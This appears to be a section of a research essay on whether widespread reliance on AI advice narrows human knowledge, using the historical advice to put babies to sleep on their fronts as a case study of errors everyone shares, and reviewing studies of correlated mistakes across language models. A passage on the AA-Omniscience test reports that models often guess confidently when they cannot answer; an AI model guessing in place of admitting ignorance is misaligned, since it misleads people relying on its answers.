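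The breadth of training matters as well as its speed. Suppose a farming community knows about soil and a fishing community knows about the sea. Each has a local AI that learns about its community's subject from that community alone. The farmers rely on the soil AI more than the fishers do, and the reverse is true of the sea AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that these local AIs lead to better learning about both subjects than having no AI. Replacing them with a single global AI makes learning about at least one of the subjects worse.

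This second result assumes that the global AI gives the two communities the same weights on every subject, so it cannot give more weight to farmers on soil and to fishers on the sea. A large language model can probably do this to some extent, since its training text shows who knows about what. The result is a stronger argument against treating all text alike than against large models as such. Acemoglu and colleagues leave the case of several global AIs, which is closer to today's market, to future research.

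### Who keeps finding things out?

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) uses the term "knowledge collapse" for a narrowing of what people know that could result from widespread reliance on AI systems whose output feeds back into them. In the default version of Peterson's model, making AI-generated content 20 per cent cheaper than other sources leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than they would be without the discount.

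People can look beyond the AI, so the outcome depends on whether they find it worth the effort. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) applies Rogers' paradox, a version of this problem from the study of cultural evolution, to AI. Suppose the right practice has a payoff of 1, and finding it out for oneself reduces that payoff by 0.2, while copying involves no reduction. In each generation, there is a 10 per cent chance that conditions change and a different practice becomes right.

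People who find out for themselves always get 0.8. If nearly everybody does so, a person who copies is right 90 per cent of the time and gets 0.9, so copying spreads. But as it spreads, copiers more often copy other copiers, whose information is older. The two ways of learning become equally good when 44 per cent of people still find out for themselves. Copiers are then right 80 per cent of the time, and everyone gets 0.8, the same as if copying had never been possible.

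Le shows that the same balance arises when people can ask a model that learns from what people write. Some people have to keep finding things out for themselves, and the model's reliability settles at the level where doing so is just worthwhile. This holds even in an unchanging world, because copies lose information. Le trained a simple language model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained each later model on text that the previous one had produced. After 12 generations, the training text contained only 20 per cent of the original rare words. That share rose to 49 per cent when a tenth of each generation's text came from the book itself, and to 86 per cent when half did.

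People can avoid Rogers' paradox by copying a practice first, checking whether it works, and learning for themselves only if it does not. According to Le, a simulation by Collins and colleagues (2026) found that this strategy also makes a population better off when people copy an AI. The strategy requires that people can tell whether the practice works.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) argue in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* that personal advice from AI could weaken people's motive to find things out. When a person works out how to invest her savings, she learns about her own needs and about how shares and bonds behave. Some of that general knowledge reaches other people, who can build on it. If an AI tells her exactly what to buy, it saves her the effort, but the community loses what she would have passed on. Each person gains from the advice, but the shared knowledge everyone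 depends on shrinks, and in the paper's model it can eventually disappear.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, more accurate personal advice helps people up to a point, beyond which it leaves them worse off in the long run. This seems to contradict Fazelpour and colleagues, who found personal advice to be the best kind. The results differ mainly because Fazelpour and colleagues fixed how much people explored at each rate of AI use, while Acemoglu and colleagues let people reduce their effort when the advice improved. Personal advice may therefore preserve variety among people who continue to experiment but reduce the number who do.

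Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the collapse happens only if people reduce their effort sharply as AI improves, and that nobody has measured the size of this response for the model. The most relevant evidence they cite comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT launched, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. But programmers may be solving the same problems in private chats, or using the time they save to work on harder problems and publish the results. Kallel and El Louadi argue that the mechanism would fail if most of the saved effort went into new public knowledge.

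Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, reach a similar conclusion from a different assumption, that AI produces worse work as more people use it because it increasingly learns from its own output. In one of their examples, two people share the benefits of a joint task, and each person's part takes less effort with AI. Half the population ends up using AI, and by then its quality has fallen so far that everyone, including those who still do the work themselves, is 10 per cent worse off than they would be without AI.

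That example relies on a steep decline in quality, and there is little sign of one so far. Chatbots have become much more capable while AI-written text has spread across the web, and Wright and colleagues found that the answers of most model families had become more varied. Developers can also choose their training text and keep older human writing, but this doesn't supply the results of experiments that people no longer run.

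## How does an error that everyone shares come to light?

A population that stops experimenting may also fail to notice that something everyone does is harmful. Chatbots are too new to provide a long-running example, but printed advice does. From the mid-1950s to the late 1980s, many doctors and childcare books encouraged parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. That position greatly increases the risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death), in which an apparently healthy baby dies and investigation finds no cause. The error lasted for decades even though many families never adopted the practice.

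### How the advice came and went

*Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 83 books and pamphlets on infant care available in Britain between 1940 and 2002. Until the mid-1950s, all but one favoured putting babies to sleep on their backs or sides. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended the back in the 1955 edition of *Baby and Child Care* and the front in the 1956 edition. He later argued that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might flatten one side of its head. Many authors repeated these arguments, which rested on untested theory. The last text to favour the front appeared in 1988.

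Högberg and Bergström (2000), in *Suffocated prone*, describe the episode as doctors turning a routine for patients into advice for everyone. They point out that false advice of this kind can do great harm simply because so many people follow it.

As early as 1944, the pathologist Harold Abramson noticed that two thirds of the babies in New York State who had apparently suffocated were lying face down, although babies did not usually sleep that way then. A brief campaign against front sleeping followed. A year later a paediatrician covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and with a rubber sheet, found that their oxygen fell only under the rubber sheet, and rejected Abramson's explanation.

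Later, a large American study found that 85 per cent of SIDS victims were on their fronts. Its investigator asserted, without reporting any data on living babies, that front sleeping was about as common in the rest of the community. Abramson's observation had stood out because front sleeping was unusual at the time, but a higher figure seemed unremarkable once the position was common.

Parents could also see benefits in putting babies to sleep on their fronts. Gilbert and colleagues report that babies sleep longer in that position, probably because they are harder to rouse, and that their heads stay rounder. A parent who copied the neighbours with the best-rested baby would have copied the more dangerous practice, as in Henrich's manioc story.

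### What the places that differed revealed

Most studies of SIDS compared babies who had died with living babies from the same community. The usual measure is the odds ratio. In each group, researchers divide the number of babies who slept on their fronts by the number who did not, then divide the result for the babies who died by the result for the living babies. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. Because SIDS is rare, an odds ratio of 3 means roughly three times the risk.

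Gilbert and colleagues combined the results of 40 studies. The table gives simple odds ratios calculated from the percentages in two of them.

| Study | Babies who died, share on front | Comparison babies, share on front | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1986–87 | 44% of 16 | 6% of 32 | About 12 |
| United States, 1978–79 | 81% of 757 | 72% of 757 | 1.7 |

The Hong Kong study was so small that its data are compatible with an odds ratio anywhere from about 2 to 66. But Hong Kong was also useful because parents there followed a different practice, the Chinese one of putting babies on their backs. *Informal knowledge transfer in the period before formal health education programmes* (Hilliard, Jenkins and colleagues, 2007) reports that a British newspaper suggested this practice might explain Hong Kong's low rate of SIDS.

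Dutch parents changed how they put babies to sleep twice within 20 years. They had not traditionally put babies on their fronts, and *The Politics of Cot Death* (Robinson, 2003) traces the change to front sleeping to a talk at a Vienna congress in 1971 that convinced the Dutch paediatricians who heard it. *An analysis of trends in the incidence of sudden infant death* (Engelberts, Kostense and de Jonge, 1991) reports that the Dutch rate of SIDS rose from 0.44 per 1,000 births in 1969 to between 1.08 and 1.31 in 1977–87. National surveys showed that front sleeping changed over the same period.

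In October 1987 a widely publicised lecture warned Dutch parents of the possible danger, and they began to return to the older positions. By 1991 the cot death rate was back to 0.44 (de Jonge, Burgmeijer and colleagues, 1993, *Sleeping position for infants and cot death in The Netherlands 1985-91*).

Part of the earlier rise in recorded SIDS may have come from doctors labelling deaths differently. They autopsied only 50 to 60 per cent of the infants who died, and total deaths between one week and one year of age stayed at about 4 to 4.5 per 1,000 while recorded SIDS was rising. But relabelling cannot explain why total deaths then fell from 4.1 per 1,000 in 1985 to 2.9 in 1989. That fall was larger than the fall in SIDS, so something else must also have been improving.

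Other countries had a similar experience. *Läkarråd ökade risken för plötslig spädbarnsdöd*, by Högberg and Bergström, describes how SIDS deaths in Sweden rose from about 30 or 40 a year to about 125, then more than halved after the advice changed in 1992–94. Gilbert and colleagues report falls of 50 to 70 per cent in many countries. They consider these falls the strongest evidence that front sleeping was harmful, and this evidence appeared only after parents abandoned the practice.

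### How agreement hides harm

Variation affects the power of a study as well as the speed of copying. Jakiela, in *Power Calculations*, gives a standard formula for the smallest difference that a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting. Rearranged to give the number of people the study needs, it is

N = 7.84 × σ² / (d² × p(1 − p)).

Here p is the share of people who follow the practice, d is the difference in results that the study should be able to detect, and σ² is the variance of the results. The factor p(1 − p), which also appears in the formula for copying, is largest when half the people follow the practice, so an equal split usually gives a study the most power, as the research organisation J-PAL advises.

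Suppose front sleeping adds two deaths per 1,000 babies, and the average death rate is also two per 1,000. For an event this rare, the variance is close to the average rate, so σ² is about 0.002. The formula is only approximate here, but it gives a good idea of the scale.

| Share following the practice | Babies the study needs | Babies among them who do not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16,000 | 7,800 |
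| 0.9 | 44,000 | 4,400 |
| 0.99 | 396,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.999 | 3.9 million | 3,900 |
| 1 | No number is enough | 0 |

When 99 per cent of families follow the practice, the study needs about 25 times as many babies as when half do. As the last column shows, a study of any size needs about 4,000 babies whose parents do something different, and these babies become harder to find as agreement grows. A country with 700,000 births a year would still have 7,000 of them at 99 per cent agreement, which would be enough if somebody recorded how every baby slept.

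Records on that scale are rare. *Prospective cohort study of prone sleeping position and sudden infant death syndrome* (1991) followed 3,110 babies at high risk, 23 of whom died of SIDS. Sleeping position was known for only 15 of the 23. Studies that start with babies who died and compare them with living babies need far fewer participants, but they too lose statistical power as more babies are put to sleep in the same position.

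Studies that compare people within a population can mislead when everyone follows the same practice. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, argued that if everyone is exposed to a cause, these comparisons show only which people are most susceptible to it. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, research would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Similarly, if every baby had slept on its front, researchers might have found that premature babies died more often and never suspected the sleeping position.

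### When careful families follow bad advice

Front sleeping appeared less dangerous in studies where more of the comparison babies slept on their fronts, although an odds ratio should not depend on how common a practice is. Gilbert and colleagues think this probably reflects a "healthy adopter" effect, in which families whose babies were already at low risk were more likely to follow the prevailing advice. Those babies' lower risk would have hidden part of the harm the advice did.

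A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half of families are at low risk and half are at high risk. Among babies who sleep on their backs, one in 1,000 dies in the low-risk group and three in 1,000 die in the high-risk group. Front sleeping triples the risk in both groups. Whatever the advice is, 80 per cent of low-risk families and 40 per cent of high-risk families follow it.

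| Prevailing advice | Deaths per 1,000 on the front | Deaths per 1,000 on the back | Apparent increase in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep on the front | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2 times |
| Sleep on the back | 7.5 | 1.7 | 4.5 times |

The true danger is the same in both rows, but it looks more than twice as great after the advice changes. Gilbert and colleagues found a similar pattern in real studies, with a combined odds ratio for front compared with back sleeping of 2.95 before the advice changed and 6.91 afterwards. They also offer other explanations. Bereaved parents may have been reluctant to report a position they had learned was harmful, and researchers may have been less likely to publish findings that contradicted the advice of the day.

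In the example, the effect makes the risk from any harmful practice look a third lower than it is while the harmful advice is in force. A practice that raised the risk by half would look safe. The danger of front sleeping was large enough to be detected anyway, but smaller dangers may not be. Side sleeping raises the risk by about 36 per cent, according to The Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position*. Official bodies at first accepted it as an alternative to front sleeping, and the American Academy of Pediatrics did not withdraw its approval until 1996.

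### Evidence that nobody put together

People did not all agree on front sleeping, and the error would have been hard to find if nearly everyone had. In the studies that Gilbert and colleagues reviewed, 11 per cent of British comparison babies slept on their fronts in London around 1960, and 25 per cent did in several British regions in the late 1970s. Even in Avon in the late 1980s, the share was only 58 per cent. The books also disagreed, and one in 1966 called front sleeping "an American fashion to strengthen the back" and warned of suffocation.

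By 1970, researchers had published two studies of sleeping position, from London and Northern Ireland. Combined, they give an odds ratio of 2.93 for front compared with back sleeping (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). But nobody combined them at the time, and nobody published another study until 1986, although several teams had collected data. The first overview of the evidence appeared in 1988.

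Gilbert and colleagues suggest several reasons for the delay. Researchers often grouped back sleeping with side sleeping, which made front sleeping look less dangerous. They treated position as one of many factors, and they did not review earlier results systematically. The lead investigator in Northern Ireland also doubted his own finding. In Britain, experts attributed the rise in SIDS to doctors reclassifying deaths.

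British SIDS deaths began to fall in 1988, three years before the national campaign. Hilliard and colleagues searched *The Times* and the *Guardian* for 1985–91 and found 249 articles on SIDS, but only seven published before 1991 mentioned sleeping position. Writers in nursing journals expressed a lot of doubt. The researchers suggest that parents responded to weak signals, some of which reached them informally. In this case, parents may have learned faster from other people than from official advice.

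Gilbert and colleagues estimate that front sleeping caused about 11,000 excess deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. The first figure assumes that without front sleeping, the death rate would have been the same throughout as in the year after the campaign. They argue that a systematic review from 1970 onwards might have prevented deaths on this scale. That is probably too hopeful, because the two studies available in 1970 gave an imprecise combined result, and doctors were slow to accept much better evidence later. But a review in 1970 could have prompted more research 16 years sooner.

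The case therefore only partly supports the worry about lost variation. All the evidence of harm depended on some babies sleeping in a different position, but the harm went unnoticed for 18 years because nobody compared the results. AI might have helped, because a model that can search medical journals could combine scattered studies in minutes. But a model that had learned from the childcare books of 1975 might well have recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts.

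### Which errors in AI advice would people notice?

People can detect some errors without a comparison group. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for an election, anyone can look up the right one. Advice about what to do is harder to check, and whether people notice that it is bad depends largely on how soon, how visibly and how often it does harm.

| Harm | Example of bad advice | What it would take to notice |
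|---|---|---|
| Soon, obvious and common | A recipe that makes most people ill | Each user's own experience |
| Soon and obvious, but rare | A dangerous sleeping position for babies | Pooled records of many cases, with comparisons |
| Late | A diet that damages the heart after decades | Long records of who ate what |
| Slight or hard to see | A savings plan that earns a little less than it could | Careful measurement in large groups |

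People can detect the first kind of harm by comparing the result with their own past, so uniform advice does little to hide it. No single family could judge the sleeping position from its own experience, because babies also died on their backs and most babies who slept on their fronts survived. When harm appears late, everyone may have followed the advice for years before the first results arrive. Slight harm may never alarm anyone, although a small loss to each of a billion people would add up to a large loss.

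User ratings would mostly catch errors of the first kind, and they could make the others worse. A parent who rated a chatbot's advice the next morning would probably have given front sleeping a high score, because the baby slept longer. If the developer then trained the model on such ratings, the model would recommend front sleeping more often.

### Who could serve as a comparison group?

People who do not use AI are the obvious comparison group, but they are becoming scarce and unusual. In early 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that its trial no longer reliably measured how much AI speeds up programmers, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part as they did not want to work without AI. Those who depended on it most were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate the speed-up.

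Researchers can also pay people to stop using AI for a while. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach partly because the number of non-users is shrinking. The study randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The researchers screened 7,900 people and accepted only those willing to abstain for $40 a week, so the people who depend on AI most may again be missing.

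The people who abstained for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by a tenth of a standard deviation. In about 8 per cent of their written answers, they mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes. Taking AI away can therefore lead people back to older sources of advice, which is necessary for a comparison group.

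However, non-users may hear a chatbot's advice from relatives and colleagues. Suppose all AI users follow a harmful practice, and 60 per cent of non-users have picked it up this way. The difference in results between the two groups is then only 40 per cent of the practice's true effect. Because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference, a study would need about six times as many people to detect it as it would if no non-users followed the practice.

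Comparing users with non-users also measures AI's combined effect on the users. If a chatbot improves people's health in ten ways and harms it in one, its users will probably look healthier overall. Researchers would find the harm only if they separately measured the outcome it affects.

Health statistics from before 2022 will remain available, and they provide a comparison group that chatbots could not have affected. The Dutch figures show how useful such a record can be. But the Dutch advice changed abruptly after a single lecture, while chatbot use has grown over several years alongside many other changes, which makes its effects harder to isolate.

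Users of different chatbots can also be compared with one another. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to everybody, there was no longer any group of ChatGPT users without it. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) therefore compares 945 households that used ChatGPT with 429 that used only Google's Gemini. This works well for a feature that one product has and the other lacks. It would not reveal a mistake that both models make. (Whether one model can catch another's mistakes is a separate question.)

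### Bans and new versions as accidental experiments

Sometimes an outside event takes AI away from a whole group of people at once. In 2023, for example, Italy's ban made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. Users had not chosen to stop, so comparing people with and without access avoids much of the healthy-adopter problem.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the public activity of 88,022 people on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They compared programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced the productivity of programmers in Italy by 6.4 per cent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code increased by 9.6 per cent.

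Kreitmeir and Raschky had studied the same ban, but only from four days before it began to four days after. Bonabi and colleagues report that this study found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, and that less experienced programmers seemed to do better without ChatGPT. The conflicting findings suggest that the measured effect can depend on the length of the study, even for work whose results appear within days.

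The ban was also incomplete. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports a sharp rise in Italian searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day after the ban, their share of searches was 52 percentage points higher than expected. An earlier paper on the ban, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that output fell by a large amount but only briefly, and attributed the quick recovery to users who got around the block. If half of Italian users did so, a comparison of the two countries would show only about half of ChatGPT's real effect.

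Researchers can learn little about customs from a ban like Italy's. Four weeks is long enough to affect how much code people write, but a parent who learned a baby's sleeping position from a chatbot in February would not forget it in April, and the harm from a bad diet would hardly change in that time. The ban also removed all of ChatGPT's advice at once, so researchers could not use it to isolate the effect of one mistaken recommendation.

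Researchers can test for a shared error more precisely when a model is updated. If the new version recommends a different practice from the old one, they can look for a change in results soon after the switch, as Qiu and colleagues did with people's messages. But if a company updates everyone on the same day, researchers can only compare results before and after the update, and if paying customers get the new version first, they may differ from other users in ways that affect the results. The method also fails when the new version repeats the old one's mistake, which is likely if the mistake is common in the text that both were trained on.

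Local changes in advice helped to settle whether sleeping position affects the risk of sudden infant death. In Avon, front sleeping among babies in the comparison group fell from 58 per cent to 28 per cent around the time of local publicity about its dangers, before the national campaign. Wigfield, Fleming and colleagues (1992), in *Can the fall in Avon's sudden infant death rate be explained*, used this change to study the effect on deaths. A global chatbot rarely changes its advice in one area before others, so it rarely allows this kind of comparison.

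### Does anyone know who followed what advice?

Gilbert and colleagues could reconstruct the history of the advice because libraries had kept the books. Chatbot conversations are private, and two parents who ask the same question may get different answers. To trace a harm to AI advice, researchers would need to know what the model recommended at the time, who followed it and what happened to them.

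AI companies hold much of the first kind of information. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used programs to classify more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. The companies could presumably search for advice about babies in the same way. Independent researchers cannot easily do so, and even a complete archive would not show whether a parent took the advice or what happened to the child.

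Some advice still leaves a public record. The number of questions on Stack Overflow fell after ChatGPT appeared, but *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports no such fall in Reddit communities where people ask for information. The best estimate is a 5 per cent rise, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent. However, the people who still post may not be typical, and they seldom report back years later.

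Researchers can record what people do without knowing where they learned it. Since 1987, researchers in the Netherlands have carried out 11 surveys of how parents put their babies to sleep. Kanits, L'Hoir and colleagues (2021), in *Renewed Attention Needed for Prevention of Sudden Unexpected Death in Infancy*, found that the share of babies who slept on their backs had fallen from 92 per cent in 2010/11 to 83 per cent in 2017. The 2017 survey recruited parents mainly online, so part of the drop may come from the change of method. A survey like this would also reveal a shift caused by AI advice, but only in practices that somebody had thought to ask about.

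### Can trials replace natural variation?

A randomised trial creates its own variation. Even if 99.9 per cent of families follow a practice, researchers can assign half the participants to an alternative, which brings p back to 0.5 within the trial. Random assignment also spreads careful and careless families evenly between the two groups, which removes the healthy-adopter effect. The hospital trial by Chen and colleagues used random assignment to measure how a chatbot affected prescriptions. If trials are cheap and common enough, it may matter little that everyone outside them does the same thing.

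But someone must first suspect the practice, or at least think it worth testing, because researchers cannot test all of the thousands that people follow. Suspicion often begins with an observed difference, as when Abramson noticed that babies who died were lying in an unusual position. When a practice is universal, a theory about how it works might still lead someone to suspect it, but theory was a poor guide to sleeping position. It misled Spock, and the experiment with blankets wrongly reassured doctors.

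Gilbert and colleagues found no randomised trials of sleeping position and SIDS. By the formula above, even a trial with an equal split would have needed about 16,000 babies. Few people will pay for a trial that large while nobody suspects a practice, and once the evidence of danger is strong, researchers can't ethically ask parents to take the risk. Trials are therefore most useful when there is some doubt about a practice but no strong evidence against it.

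Zhao and colleagues' approach avoids part of this problem, because researchers can withdraw AI as a whole without suspecting any particular piece of advice. A much larger and longer trial of this kind might pick up harms that nobody had predicted, if it recorded a wide range of results. A trial in 1956 that measured only how long babies slept, for example, would probably have supported Spock's new advice.

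## Can a second AI model catch the first one's mistake?

Today's models catch some of one another's mistakes, but far fewer than independent advisers would, and the most capable models share a larger proportion of their mistakes. A parent who doubts a chatbot's advice can ask another company's model the same question within seconds. If the second model is right where the first was wrong, she can see from their disagreement that there may be a mistake. The disagreement may also help other people, because the two models' users will act differently and someone can compare the results.

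### Why second opinions work

Suppose five advisers answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is then right 94 per cent of the time, because the vote fails only if at least three are wrong at once. If the five always give the same answer, the vote is right only 80 per cent of the time. A unanimous answer is wrong about once in 1,000 times when the advisers are independent, but once in five when they are identical.

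Real advisers fall between these extremes. The correlation of their errors, ρ, is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make mistakes on the same questions. If two advisers are each right with probability p, the second is right on a share p(1 − ρ) of the questions that the first gets wrong. With p at 80 per cent, this share is 80 per cent when ρ is 0, 46 per cent when ρ is 0.42, and zero when ρ is 1. Even when the second adviser is right and the first is wrong, the person asking learns only that the two disagree, and if they are equally reliable, either could be wrong.

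For a larger group, the effective number of advisers is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of advisers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula measures how far errors cancel out when people average several estimates. If each adviser's error has variance σ², the average of n advisers has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent advisers has a variance of σ²/m, and the two are equal when m is the effective number.

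Six models with a ρ of 0.42 therefore count as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.42), or 1.94 independent advisers. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.4 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985) warned in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly when sources depend on one another.

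### How often models are wrong together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 exam questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random picks among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

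Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers to mark another's. This method scored weaker models too high, because it accepted wrong answers that matched the marking model's own mistakes. It scored stronger models too low, because it rejected right answers to questions the marking model had got wrong.

Two later studies calculated the effective number for panels of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and Kohli treated the most common human answer as correct. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent advisers. Two further sets of 1,000 questions gave similar results.

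All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. Answers were still more likely to be right when the models agreed. The majority was right on 91 per cent of the unanimous questions and 63 per cent of the others. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

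Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used newer models and a different task, choosing the better of two answers to a request. The six leading models they tested were OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, xAI's Grok 4.5 and three of Google's Gemini models. On 400 pairs of answers, the six had an average error correlation of 0.44 and were equivalent to 1.88 independent advisers. Errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as among the Gemini models, so switching to another company's model added little independence.

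Adding five weaker open models, which anyone can download, raised the effective number to 3.83. The weaker models' errors were almost unrelated to those of the leading models (average correlation 0.07). But a higher effective number does not guarantee better answers. By majority vote, all 11 models together chose the better answer 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of 300 pairs, where the leading models were much less accurate, the 11 did better, with 71.3 per cent against 68.0 for the three.

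The next table applies the formula p(1 − ρ) to the averages Hossain and colleagues found on the 400 pairs. It gives approximate results for two models of the same kind.

| Kind of model | Accuracy | Correlation of errors | First model's errors per 100 questions | Of these, second model is right on | Both are wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, for comparison | 80% | 0 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
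| Weaker open models | 66% | 0.20 | 34 | 18 | 16 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

If the parent consulted two leading models, the second would be right on only about 40 per cent of the first one's errors. With two weaker models, the second would be right on more than half. But the leading models make so few errors that both would be wrong on only five questions in 100, compared with 16 for the weaker models, so the parent is much better off with two leading models. On those five questions, though, the second model would confirm the first one's mistake, and users of one model could not serve as a comparison group for users of the other.

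### When a vote loses to the best model

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent.

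The 15 models had an average accuracy of about 75 per cent, and the vote still did better than 11 of them. Someone who doesn't know which model is best would therefore gain by polling them all. But if the models' errors had been independent, a vote among 15 models with that average accuracy would have reached about 98 per cent. The actual vote fell well short of that because the models made errors on the same questions.

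At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the models collectively "know" the answer. This is weak evidence, because 15 random guesses among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7 per cent of the time. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair. Two depended on a document the models had not seen, and another included an option whose words and figures did not match.

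Differences in skill also make it harder for a vote to beat the best adviser, including when the advisers are people. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports that groups reading images of the spine did better than their best member only when the members were about equally skilled. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* reports that radiologists' pooled judgements in breast-cancer screening were more accurate than the best radiologist's. The 15 models' accuracy on Colombian law ranged from 58 to 91 per cent, so their vote had both problems.

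### Reasons to be careful with these numbers

Multiple-choice tests offer few wrong answers. When there are only two options, as in the task that Hossain and colleagues used, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. With four options, one wrong answer may be much more tempting than the others. Suppose that 70 per cent of all mistakes on a question go to one wrong option and 15 per cent to each of the other two. Two advisers who erred independently would then pick the same wrong option 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if mistakes were spread evenly. The 60 per cent that Kim and colleagues found may therefore be largely due to tempting options, which might mislead people as well.

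Open questions can be answered wrongly in many more ways, so a second model may be less likely to make exactly the same mistake. When the models answered questions about Colombian law in their own words, only about half of the legal rules they cited were correct, and some of the others did not exist. Two models that invent a law will probably not invent the same one. But some practical questions have few possible answers. If two models are both wrong about whether a baby should sleep on its back, front or side, they could easily give the same wrong answer.

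Differences in question difficulty alone also produce some correlation between models' errors. In the earlier example, two models always got the easier questions right and succeeded independently on the harder ones. Their errors have a correlation of 0.25, although neither model learned from the other or from a common source.

Researchers have not settled how much of the correlation comes from difficulty. Kohli grouped questions by how much people disagreed about them, and found that difficulty explained only 7 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would have achieved. With finer groups, it explained about 14 per cent on the main set and up to a third on the others. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how well the weaker models did, and adjusting for it hardly changed the correlation on their main test. But the weaker models' errors were only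 weakly related to the leading models' errors, so this was a poor measure of which questions were hard for the leading models. Difficulty explained much more in Jo and colleagues' analysis, which may have counted some shared errors as difficulty.

The cause makes little difference to the parent, since the second model doesn't catch the mistake either way. It matters more for predicting what will happen as models improve. Better models should get more of the hard questions right, but they could still repeat a falsehood that is common in their training text.

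These tests also made the models choose an answer, whereas a chatbot can say that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses instead when it can't answer correctly. In autumn 2026, the firm reported rates of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of all. If both models lack a fact, a second opinion from Argon would usually reveal the problem, while one from Astra would often add another guess. A model's willingness to admit ignorance helps much less when both models have learned the same falsehood, because they may state it as confidently as anything else.

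### Asking a second model to look for errors

A person can also show the second model the first one's answer and ask what is wrong, instead of having it answer the same question without seeing that answer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 30 documents in Korean, including code, tutorials and scripts for talks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents and planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Models then reviewed the documents, and a program counted how many of the planted errors they found.

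Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh conversation, found 43 per cent of the errors between them. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 57 per cent, but this may be because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer rather than because the two models were different. On the 29 documents where every review had worked, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough to be chance.

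The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4. In the run Song used for the comparison, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, though the scoring program relied partly on matching Korean keywords. Claude's number of matched errors also varied from 29 to 56 between runs, and the comparison used the best run. The benefit of a second company's model is therefore plausible but uncertain. Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors.

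Some second reviews didn't help. A smaller, cheaper Google model did no better than a fresh review by Claude. When Claude reviewed a document again in the same conversation, it did significantly worse than in a fresh one, on a measure that counts both missed errors and false alarms. Models from other companies also raised some false alarms, objecting that tools or features didn't exist when they did. A user who can't judge such objections might replace good advice with bad.

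### Are human advisers more independent?

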